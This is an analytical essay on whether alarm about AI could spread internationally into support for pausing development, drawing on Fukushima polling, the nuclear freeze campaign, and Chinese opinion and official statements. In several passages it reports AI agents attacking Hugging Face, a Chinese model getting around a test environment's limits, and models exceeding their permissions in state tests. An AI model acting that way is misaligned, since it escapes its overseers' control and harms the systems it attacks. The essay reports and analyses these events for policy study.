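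People who become less hopeful about jobs do not necessarily support a pause. In South Korea, more than half the public expected a worse job market, yet the share who were excited about AI rose by five percentage points in the same year.

The AI Monitor shows a 14-point rise between 2024 and 2025 in the share of Indians nervous about AI. This is one of its larger swings, but it may reflect a change in who was surveyed rather than a change in opinion. In its 2025 report, Ipsos put the share at 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The 2026 report gives 63% for 2025 and omits the earlier Indian figures, which suggests that Ipsos no longer considers them comparable.

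All of these surveys also predate the most dramatic American events. Ipsos finished interviewing on 3 April 2026 and Pew in June, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In mid-September YouGov found concern about AI rising quickly among Americans. It should become clearer whether people in other countries reacted the same way when Ipsos repeats its questions. A rise in nervousness in most of the 28 countries at once would be much better evidence of a shared cause than anything since 2023.

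### Political backing outside the United States

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave one of the most prominent endorsements of a slowdown from outside the United States. The News International reports that she supported slowing AI development in her September 2026 State of the Union speech and promised to cooperate on AI safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other allies. Her support carries more weight than a campaigner's because the Commission proposes EU laws, but the speech doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

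She spoke within about a week of Amodei's call for companies to slow down. The timing suggests a shared event or contact between leaders, since a week is too short for European politicians to have waited for their voters to change their minds. She was also under no obvious pressure from European public opinion. By spring, nervousness about AI had fallen over the year in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands and had hardly changed in France. As in the United States, political support seems to have changed while public opinion stayed roughly the same.

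Europe would also lose less from a slowdown, since its companies would gain time to catch up. Von der Leyen's position is therefore weaker evidence that a government with a leading AI industry could be persuaded. It does show that America's allies can take a different position from its president, since Trump rejected a slowdown the same month.

An argument for slowing AI development could be popular in one country and have little influence elsewhere. Pew asked people in seven middle-income countries whom they trusted to regulate AI responsibly. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. Respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China most. In 11 of the 15 countries in Public First's poll, a clear majority believed China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI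 race*.

If voters follow countries they respect, as Linos's experiments suggest, Malaysians and Pakistanis may pay more attention to what China does about AI than to an American or European pause.

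## What nuclear power and nuclear arms show about shifts across borders

No government has yet had to decide whether to pause AI after a disaster, so evidence on how such a decision might spread has to come from other technologies. Nuclear power and nuclear arms offer two cases whose outcomes are known. In 2011 the Fukushima accident in Japan gave every country the same reason to reconsider nuclear power. In the early 1980s Americans campaigned for a halt to building nuclear weapons, on condition that the Soviet Union stopped too.

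### One accident, 47 countries

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out the backup power that kept its reactors under control. More than 150,000 people had to leave the area. Ten days after the tsunami, pollsters for WIN-Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011) began asking people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear energy and what they had thought of it before the earthquake.

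Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 countries, leaving out Japan. Support fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell in every country except Spain, where it hardly changed, and the falls ranged from 1 point in Colombia to 19 in Iraq. China lost 14 points and South Korea 12. (They also left out Morocco as an outlier, because support there rose by 20 points.)

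This was a single survey, so the "before" figures depend on people's memories. The pollsters had just asked them about the tsunami and the radiation leak, and Latré and colleagues think this led some to exaggerate how much their views had changed. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* reports a much bigger fall, from 54% to 38%, but the 54% probably doesn't come from an earlier poll either. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, 62% of people in that survey opposed nuclear power. About 26% of these opponents said Fukushima was the reason for their decision. They made up 16% of everyone surveyed, and adding them to the 38% gives 54%.

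Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, avoided relying on memory by collecting polls taken before and after the accident. In 23 countries, support among people with an opinion fell by about ten points. They argue that asking people to recall their earlier views overstates the change, yet their estimate is twice as large as the one based on recall. Neither figure is exact, because the two studies cover different countries and the database Bauer and colleagues used mixes questions with different wordings.

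GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011) compares answers to the same question in a few countries, from polls in 2005 and from July to September 2011. The table shows the share of people who wanted their country to build new nuclear plants.

| Country | 2005 | 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 33% | 12% | −21 |
| Germany | 22% | 7% | −15 |
| Japan | 21% | 6% | −15 |
| Mexico | 32% | 18% | −14 |
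| Russia | 22% | 9% | −13 |
| India | 33% | 23% | −10 |
| United States | 40% | 39% | −1 |
| United Kingdom | 33% | 37% | +4 |

Outside Japan, support for nuclear plants fell by an average of ten points over six years. The Fukushima accident is the obvious possible cause, but it may not explain all of the fall over such a long period. By comparison, nervousness about AI changed by less than one point on average between 2023 and 2026.

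GlobeScan's description of the United States as an exception is only partly right. American support for new plants barely moved, but the share of Americans against building any rose from 49% to 58% because fewer people declined to take a position. That increase was slightly larger than Japan's, from 76% to 84%.

Anyone who had seen support drop in one country could have predicted that it would drop almost everywhere else, but it was much harder to predict by how much.

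### Why some publics moved more than others

*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) used WIN-Gallup answers from 42 countries to look for national features that explained the differences in how much support fell. It found that support fell more in countries farther from Japan and in countries with less press freedom. Support fell less where nuclear power supplied more of the country's energy.

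Latré and colleagues analysed the same poll and disagreed with nearly all of this. The main difficulty is that a country may have several hundred respondents but has only one distance from Fukushima. Treating 23,000 people as separate tests of the effect of distance greatly overstates the evidence, which comes from comparing about 40 countries. Latré and colleagues used a multilevel model, which separates differences between people from differences between countries. In this model, support fell more in countries closer to Japan, the reverse of the earlier finding, and press freedom and reliance on nuclear power no longer made a clear difference.

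Even the new result disappeared without China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam in the sample. Support also fell more in countries that were building reactors at the time, but only if the sample included China and Russia. If so few countries can change the results of a survey this large, we should be wary of claims about which countries would react most strongly to an AI accident.

China had some of the least free media in the sample but one of the larger falls in support for nuclear power, so state control of the press did not stop a foreign accident from changing people's minds.

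Bauer and colleagues found that a country's reaction to an earlier accident could be a better predictor. Across 11 countries, the change in opinion after the 1986 Chernobyl accident correlated at 0.84 with the change after Fukushima, though with so few countries the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. Reactions to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in the United States, did not predict reactions to either later accident. Bauer and colleagues think that people interpret an accident abroad through the memories and arguments their own country already has. If so, reactions to the first major AI disaster will be especially hard to forecast, because no country will have an earlier one to remember.

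### How long the change lasted

In most places, opinion started to recover fairly soon. A year after the accident, Wallard, Duffy and Cornick (2012) concluded in *After Fukushima* that the effect varied between countries and did not appear to be lasting. British support dipped in June 2011 and then rose to three points above its level before the accident. Pew found that the share of Americans who favoured more use of nuclear power fell from 47% to 39% between October 2010 and March 2011. By 2025, Gallup found American support for nuclear energy close to its record high.

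Nuclear Engineering International reports that average support rose from 38% to 45% in a later Ipsos poll. Support had increased since April 2011 in 21 of 24 countries but had fallen further in Japan, Spain and Poland. In China, researchers who returned to the same area three years after the accident found that acceptance had partly recovered.

A shift in opinion can fade without fully reversing. Bauer and colleagues note that opposition to nuclear power in Europe rose after Chernobyl and then eased, but support stayed below its earlier level.

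### From shared alarm to different laws

Germans and Russians reacted to Fukushima in much the same way. In 2005, 22% of people in each country supported new plants, and by 2011 fewer than 10% in either did. The share who wanted to close every plant as soon as possible rose from 26% to 52% in Germany and from 20% to 43% in Russia. Germany then passed a law to close all its reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023. Russia kept its energy policy. (Bauer and colleagues list Russia as an exception to the general loss of support, so the size of the Russian shift is less certain.)

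Elections don't fully explain the difference. In France, opposition to new plants rose from 66% to 83%, but the country kept getting most of its electricity from reactors. DW's *Chain reaction* (2011) reported that six months after the accident, Germany was still the only country to have abandoned nuclear power, although opposition had grown in many others.

Uekoetter (2012) calls Germany's 2011 decision to abandon nuclear power "the final step in a long farewell". An earlier government had agreed to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. Reversing that extension took an anti-nuclear movement with decades of experience and a Green party that had been in government, as well as a frightened public.

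*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) compares 12 democracies and similarly suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, most of the public agrees with the protesters, and major political allies back them. It also suggests that protest is more likely where it can build on existing organisations and debate. It offers both ideas as hypotheses for others to test. American and French officials treated Fukushima as a technical failure that better safety preparations could prevent at home. Governments could easily respond to an AI accident in a similar way, by blaming one careless company.

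The closest parallel to an AI pause came from China, whose government didn't need voters' approval. Within a week of the Fukushima accident, it suspended approvals for new nuclear plants until it had new safety rules. It lifted the suspension the following year and resumed its expansion. The pause began before WIN-Gallup started interviewing, so the drop in Chinese support that the poll found probably didn't cause it. The leaders were reacting to the same event as the public. They also had little to fear from rivals, since delaying power stations gave no other country a strategic advantage.

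Some countries acted later, and several have since changed course. Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017, after a process that began with Fukushima. In June 2026 parliament voted to overturn the ban, and opponents said they would force another referendum (Blackburn, 2026, *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*). Belgium, which was considering an exit in 2012, has stopped dismantling its reactors and wants to take them over from their operator (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Belgiens riskante Wende in der Atompolitik*).

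Spain is a clear example of imitation. In 2024, a representative of a Spanish clean-energy association defended the country's plan to close its reactors by pointing to Germany, the largest economy in Europe: "We are following them." Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) quotes the remark in an account of the Spanish election of November 2026, which pro-nuclear parties won. Energy didn't decide that election, but by then the German model looked much less attractive because Germany had relied on Russian gas and its energy prices had surged after the invasion of Ukraine. A country that pauses AI development because a respected neighbour has done so may likewise end its pause if the neighbour seems to suffer.

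### A halt that depended on the rival

Germany could close its reactors regardless of what Russia did. Like the nuclear freeze campaign, supporters of an AI pause face a harder problem, because their goal depends partly on what other countries do.

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union "immediately and jointly" stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons (*The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*). Peace groups adopted the idea as their common strategy at a conference in March 1981. Within two years, campaigns were active in every state and in two-thirds of congressional districts (National Academies, *The Nuclear Freeze*). On 12 June 1982 about 750,000 people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park (Macmillan, *Calling to Halt*).

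During 1982, 30% of American voters had a nuclear freeze proposal on their ballot, in ten states and 37 cities and counties (Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*). The campaign won in all ten states except Arizona. Polls at the time generally put support for a freeze at around seven in ten, about the same as support for a six-month AI pause in April 2023.

People supported a *mutual* freeze. The New Jersey ballot used that word, and voters there approved the proposal in every county. We can't tell from their votes whether they wanted the United States to stop alone. The day after the November elections, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued from two decades of surveys that Americans opposed agreements that would leave their country inferior or rely on the Soviet Union to police itself. Heritage, a conservative think tank, opposed the freeze,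 but supporters had accepted much the same conditions when they asked for a joint halt that each side could verify.

Verification was the weak point of the proposed nuclear freeze. *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, a 1982 article, pointed out that neither superpower had been willing to accept the intrusive inspections a freeze would need. Large numbers of voters could therefore support the freeze even though its central condition could not yet be met.

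Each government's view also depended on who was ahead. In the 1960s the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze because it feared remaining behind. By 1982 President Reagan was saying that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. His White House set up a group to counter the campaign, and he claimed that foreign agents had helped to organise its demonstrations. TIME reported a poll in which 39% of Americans agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, Forsberg recounts an allegation that the campaign held its founding meeting a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech. Forsberg had put forward the proposal more than a year before that meeting.

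In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered worried voters a different way to feel safe. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding freeze resolution that May. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze.

### What changed in Moscow

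The campaign may still have had an effect in the Soviet Union, though not by changing the minds of ordinary Russians. Soviet citizens could not organise freely, and the authorities harassed a small independent peace group that formed in Moscow in 1982.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that influence travelled through Soviet scientists and doctors, who had met their Western counterparts for years and gave reformers technical arguments for restraint. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, some of them gained access to him. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, and in 1986 he let American scientists install seismic monitors near the main Soviet test site. Evangelista thinks the centralised Soviet system made it hard for new ideas to reach the leader, but easy to carry them out once he agreed.

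The historian Lawrence Wittner gives more credit to mass protest. In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), he argues that peace movements pushed Reagan towards negotiation and helped shape Gorbachev's "new thinking". Gorbachev acknowledged a debt to the anti-war, scientific and medical movements. This is evidence for Wittner's argument, although Gorbachev also had a reason to flatter Western publics because he wanted their support.

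The opposing account is that Gorbachev made concessions because he had to, since the American military build-up and a failing Soviet economy had left his country unable to keep competing. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made a careful version of this case in 2000 that stressed economic decline more than any particular American weapon. This account explains why Soviet leaders wanted to spend less on the arms race, but it explains less well why Gorbachev began with a one-sided test halt and foreign monitors, since cheaper and less risky options were available.

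None of the explanations for the Soviet shift fits the timing well. The American freeze campaign peaked in 1982, but in late 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. Economic trouble and contact between scientists both began well before 1985, and neither had produced a similar change under earlier leaders. Most likely, economic pressure made Gorbachev look for a way out of the arms race, and the scientists helped him choose one. If so, the shift in American opinion was at most a distant contributor.

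The test halt also shows that a pause can end when only one side observes it. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about a year and a half. But the monitoring experiment helped show that inspection was possible, and a treaty with on-site inspections followed in December 1987. It abolished, rather than froze, the two countries' land-based medium-range missiles.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

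The biggest difference is that frontier AI has not caused a visible disaster on Fukushima's scale. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did little economic damage and forced nobody to leave home, and most people in the August focus groups had never heard of it. The freeze campaign had no new disaster to point to either, but everyone knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas campaigners against superintelligence have to describe something that hasn't happened.

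If an AI disaster became as widely known as Fukushima, support for restrictions would probably rise in most countries at once. The nuclear polls suggest an average rise of roughly five to ten points, and campaigners might have only a year or so before much of it faded. The rise could be larger for AI, because Latré and colleagues cite research showing that events move opinion more on subjects people haven't thought much about, and by 2011 people had been arguing about nuclear power for decades.

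Restricting AI also differs in practice from restricting nuclear power or weapons. A country that gives up nuclear power can buy other kinds of electricity, but one that pauses frontier AI may have no substitute for what its rivals develop. Governments controlled the weapons in the freeze debate, while private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the voters who would have to support a pause. Seismographs can detect underground nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run gives off no comparable signal, so inspectors would need access to chips, data centres or company records.

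## China as the hardest test

When Americans argue that a pause would be self-defeating, they nearly always have China in mind. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) breaks the argument into four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it can't slow down unless China does, China won't, and so America can't either. Thompson adds that many very intelligent people around the AI industry have told him they aren't experts on China, then defended a strategy that depends on understanding the country.

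The claim that China won't slow down is a forecast about Chinese politics. If it is wrong, an American pause would be easier to defend, and support for one might grow without anybody becoming more afraid of AI. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his own proposal was that China might not slow down too, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Others use the forecast to oppose restraint altogether. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts both and points out that the story benefits the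 people who tell it, though it could still be true.

China is also the hardest test of whether findings from one country apply to others. Its voters can't remove the national government, its censors limit what people can publish, and the party that sets AI policy also runs many of the newspapers that discuss it. If alarm about AI could slow development despite these obstacles, it could probably do so almost anywhere. Its failure in China would be much weaker evidence about Germany, which has none of them.

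### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Chinese people are far more positive about AI than Americans by every available measure. Qian's essay for the magazine Asterisk, *Boarding China’s Last Bus* (2026), cites the two best-known comparisons. One is from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and the other is from a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 per country. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese*, adds the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international survey. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a lower figure for optimism but doesn't name the survey, its sample or the question.

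| Measure | China | United States | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more beneficial than harmful | over 85% | under 45% | Stanford's AI Index |
| Willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% | Melbourne and KPMG |
| Intentionally use AI | 88% | 48% | Melbourne and KPMG |
| Trust AI | 87% | 32% | Edelman |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | – | Unnamed, cited by Xinhua |

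The first and last rows cover nearly the same question, but their results differ by at least 16 points. People may find it easier to admit that AI has "risks" than that it is "harmful", or one of the samples may contain too many graduates and city dwellers, as online samples often do. We can be fairly confident that most Chinese survey respondents like AI, but not that as many as 85% do.

None of these questions is about slowing AI down. Most Americans favour a pause when asked about it directly, and Chinese answers to the same question might surprise people on either side of the American debate.

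Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, also describes a recent Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people. Over 54% used AI. The share worried that AI would displace workers fell from 60.5% to 39.44%. The most common worry, at 45.79%, was that overusing AI would weaken people's abilities. If the fall in concern about displacement is real, it is larger than any change in the American series and in the opposite direction. Expectations about AI and jobs have been getting worse in most of the countries Ipsos tracks.

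With 7,000 respondents, the margin of error is only about one point, so chance can't explain a 21-point fall. But Wei doesn't show that the pollsters asked the same question both times. If people had to choose from a list of risks, adding an item about overuse could have led many of them to choose that instead of the item about jobs.

### Enthusiasm, or a hurry to adapt

Qian asks why a society with youth unemployment close to 17% would embrace a technology likely to take away more jobs, and traces the answer to the 1990s. In 1997 the Chinese state decided to consolidate its strategic enterprises and let the others restructure, merge or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, employers laid off half of the 300,000 industrial workers.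 Over the same decade, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold.

Qian argues that upheavals like this taught Chinese people that the only permissible response to disruption was to adapt. The enthusiasm for AI that foreigners describe is therefore partly an effort to adapt to a change that people don't believe they can refuse. A worker who expects AI to replace those who can't use it will quickly learn to use it and may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial, as may a worker who simply likes it.

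Reporters have found the fear Qian describes. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, describes workers adapting to AI while worrying that it will take their jobs. It also notes that state policies support the change, although some economists think those policies could weaken the economy. The story shows that fear and rapid adoption can coexist, but not how often they do.

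Xinhua's explanation for Chinese optimism overlaps with Qian's. The agency suggests that practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and "a society accustomed to rapid change" could all contribute. Xinhua makes being accustomed to change sound like a strength, while Qian's essay makes it sound like resignation. The surveys can't distinguish between the two.

Pollsters could test Qian's theory by comparing two regions. In the 1990s, the north-east lost its factories while the Pearl River Delta grew rich, so people in the north-east should be more likely to use AI while fearing it. If people in both regions were equally optimistic about AI, the economic changes of the 1990s would be a poor explanation for their attitudes.

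The theory also implies a difficulty for campaigners, because people who have learned to accept whatever change the state chooses are unlikely to demand a pause, however worried they are. But they would probably adapt to a pause if the state chose one.

### How candid the answers are

People in China have more reason than most Americans to be careful with pollsters. They may doubt that their answers are anonymous. The government promotes AI as a source of growth, so a person who calls AI harmful is mildly disagreeing with national policy. Survey companies also have to be careful, since foreign organisations need official approval to run surveys in China and could lose it by asking awkward questions.

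A list experiment is one way to get more honest answers. Suppose researchers show 1,000 people three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. Another 1,000 people see the same three statements plus "China should slow down AI development". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.9, then about 30% of people must agree with the extra one:

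$$\text{hidden support} = \bar{x}_{\text{four statements}} - \bar{x}_{\text{three statements}} = 1.9 - 1.6 = 0.3$$

Protecting respondents' privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about eight points, compared with about two for asking all 2,000 people directly.

Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in an online survey in China, published in 2019. Direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 points. If people exaggerated their approval of AI by as much, the 85% in Stanford's index would fall to 60%, which is still well above the American figure. The true exaggeration is probably smaller, because criticising a chatbot is safer than criticising the Communist Party. Fear of the authorities therefore probably does not explain the whole gap with Americans. It could distort answers about a pause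 much more, since anyone who said yes would be asking the state to abandon one of its main economic policies.

### How policy could change without elections

Chinese public opinion can influence policy even though citizens can't vote their leaders out. Leaders worry about unrest, and they need people to keep using the technology they promote. Xiao Qian, deputy head of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a major accident would damage public trust in AI products and so hurt the industry. She says this in Cao (曹, 2026), *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, an article in the state newspaper Guangming Daily about containing AI that oversteps its limits.

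Fear for jobs could reach the government in the same way without leading to a pause, because officials could protect workers from dismissal without restricting frontier AI. Wei links to a report that a Chinese court rejected cost-cutting through AI as legal grounds for firing workers.

A policy change on frontier AI is more likely to start with experts. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, has run its own tests of how models behave when something blocks their goal. Hu Naying, a safety official there, says in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's (新华每日电讯) *AI越界警示* (2026) that some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. She cautions that such incidents don't prove AI is generally out of control, but she wants stricter controls for more dangerous models and independent testing before release, and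 she thinks China should act before the risks become widespread. Officials can't easily dismiss this as a foreign worry, because a Chinese state institute ran the tests.

Experts also reach the Party through its newspapers. In January 2026 its main newspaper, the People's Daily, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 彭 和 曾, 2026), a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. One of the two speakers, Zeng Yi, is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and runs an AI safety institute. Articles like this show other officials and academics which ideas they can discuss openly, and no one can propose a policy based on an idea until it can be discussed.

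*Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum essay about how AI treaties might fail, describes Chinese regulators as following state or Party mandates and enforcing AI rules in "selective and uneven" campaigns, with bursts of activity instead of steady supervision. If the leadership decided to halt large training runs, regulators could probably stop them quickly. Keeping them stopped for years would be harder, and foreign governments would have good reason to ask for inspections.

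Chinese policy therefore depends on the leadership. Experts could convince one another for years without changing it, but if they convinced Xi, it could change within weeks. Soviet scientists were in a similar position before they eventually reached Gorbachev.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

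Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (Jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his assessment along with two reservations. Some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so some Chinese readers may not have thought of an AI that rapidly improves itself.

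The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. It comes after deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and the danger that automated weapons will escalate a war. Qing's remedies are much milder than the warning might suggest, and they don't include slowing AI development. Qing asks governments to set red lines for safety but leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Qing also recommends that countries begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

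Still, the sentence was deliberate. On 27 November the journal's website, 求是网, republished the section on risks as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) and kept the words about human survival.

Chinese officials had been moving towards this language for two years. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, traces the shift through documents and speeches. The table combines these with the Qiushi essay.

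| Date | Who | What they wrote or said about losing control | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Experts working under China's internet regulator | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | A general safety framework |
| September 2025 | The internet regulator | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence | "Preventing loss of control" as a principle |
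| May 2026 | The internet regulator and other agencies | AI agents carry a risk of "operational loss of control" | Developers able to detect and block bad behaviour, and users who keep the final decision |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI should "always remain under human control" | Close attention to AI's risks |
| November 2026 | Qing Yuan in Qiushi | Frontier models show signs of escaping, with a possible threat to human survival | Red lines, with room for innovation |

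An expert commentary published on the regulator's website after the 2025 framework came out had already mentioned threats to "human survival and development". The main change in November was the standing of the outlet.

Chinese regulators wrote about AI seeking power almost two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before American company leaders called for a slowdown. Those events can't have started the concern in China, though they may have strengthened it.

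Legislation is moving in the same direction. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into a broader AI law. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. An AI law could give regulators a legal basis for stopping a dangerous training run, but neither announcement committed the government to that, and a planning agency has obvious reasons to want rules that help companies grow.

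### The same incident, with a different moral

Chinese readers heard about the July incident quickly and in detail. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, began by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong compared OpenAI's agents to students who climb out of an exam hall and search the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary quoted both the sceptic Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. It concluded that more and more people saw the risk as real.

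An American campaigner could have written most of that, but not the ending, where Zhong wrote that refusing to develop AI was definitely not the answer. Zhong blamed the incident on the United States for leaving safety to the market. Zhong also wrote that Europe regulated so strictly that it held back innovation, implying that China had the balance right.

Even the facts changed slightly as Chinese writers retold them. Reuters reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to analyse the break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. Cao wrote that the model had blocked the attack. This change turns a point in favour of open models into a story about a Chinese company coming to the rescue.

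Chinese systems have the same problem, so officials can't treat it as purely American. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Chinese media also reported American warnings before the September call for a slowdown. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report about Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A state news site carried the report on 10 September. On the same day, Guancha (观察者网) published *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), an alarmed account of an essay by Jakub Pachocki, and told readers that humans might be losing their understanding and control of AI.

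The tone changed after Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he asked for limits on chip sales to China. In an editorial, the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, objected that stoking fear and confrontation would damage global AI governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). The Global Times editorial didn't deny the danger, but claimed that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

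Zhou Shuchun gave a calmer reply on 23 September in a China Daily column, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). Zhou conceded that fears of AI outpacing human control were "not entirely unfounded" and thought the July incident showed that frontier models were gradually learning to improve themselves. But Zhou considered it already settled that AI should be developed, and saw the question as how to develop and govern it effectively.

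The steering wheel is a better image when developers know that the steering works. They don't know that if a model might pursue goals they didn't intend, which is the danger Qing described in Qiushi. A driver who doubts the steering would normally slow down until somebody had checked it.

### Three ways to read the Chinese statements

Chinese elites may be growing alarmed for the same reasons as Americans. They know about the same incidents, they quote some of the same scientists, and a Chinese state institute has found similar behaviour in its own tests. On this reading, the Chinese debate is a few months or years behind the American one and could catch up suddenly.

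Chinese companies don't fit this picture very well. One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls this kind of self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they see the self-improvement that worried Amodei mostly as a way to build better products.

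The warnings could also be diplomatic positioning. Qing argues that the risks are too large for any single country, which supports China's case for international bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China and 28 other countries founded a new body at the July conference in Shanghai, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). Qing also uses the essay to attack export controls, and it appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Trump told reporters they would "do some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

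The essay's timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ran in the journal's 22nd issue of the year, which fits an ordinary twice-monthly schedule. Diplomacy also can't explain why Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control in 2024 rules and guidance for Chinese developers. It better explains how officials respond to Americans from week to week. After dismissing Amodei's appeal as fearmongering, the foreign ministry politely "attached importance" to Trump's decision to rename AI "super intelligence", as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports.

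The remaining possibility is that the state wants firm control over AI without slowing it down. Most of the statements fit this reading. According to Wang (王, 2026), *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径*, Xi has compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xiao Qian believes that failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity in the age of AI. Interrupting development would also be expensive, since China's AI industry passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and is expected to grow by more than 30% this year.

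"Control" also covers more in China than in most American discussions of AI. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so an official who promises AI safety may be thinking of a runaway model, a cyberattack or a threat to the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI in September, including one to the security of the political regime. He also worried that American models could endanger China's critical computer systems. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) goes further, treating China's part in the AI race as inseparable from keeping the Party in control.

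Fear of losing political control could make China more cautious than the United States about what AI products are allowed to do. But that fear gives the government no clear reason to build them more slowly, and fear of American models is a reason to build them faster.

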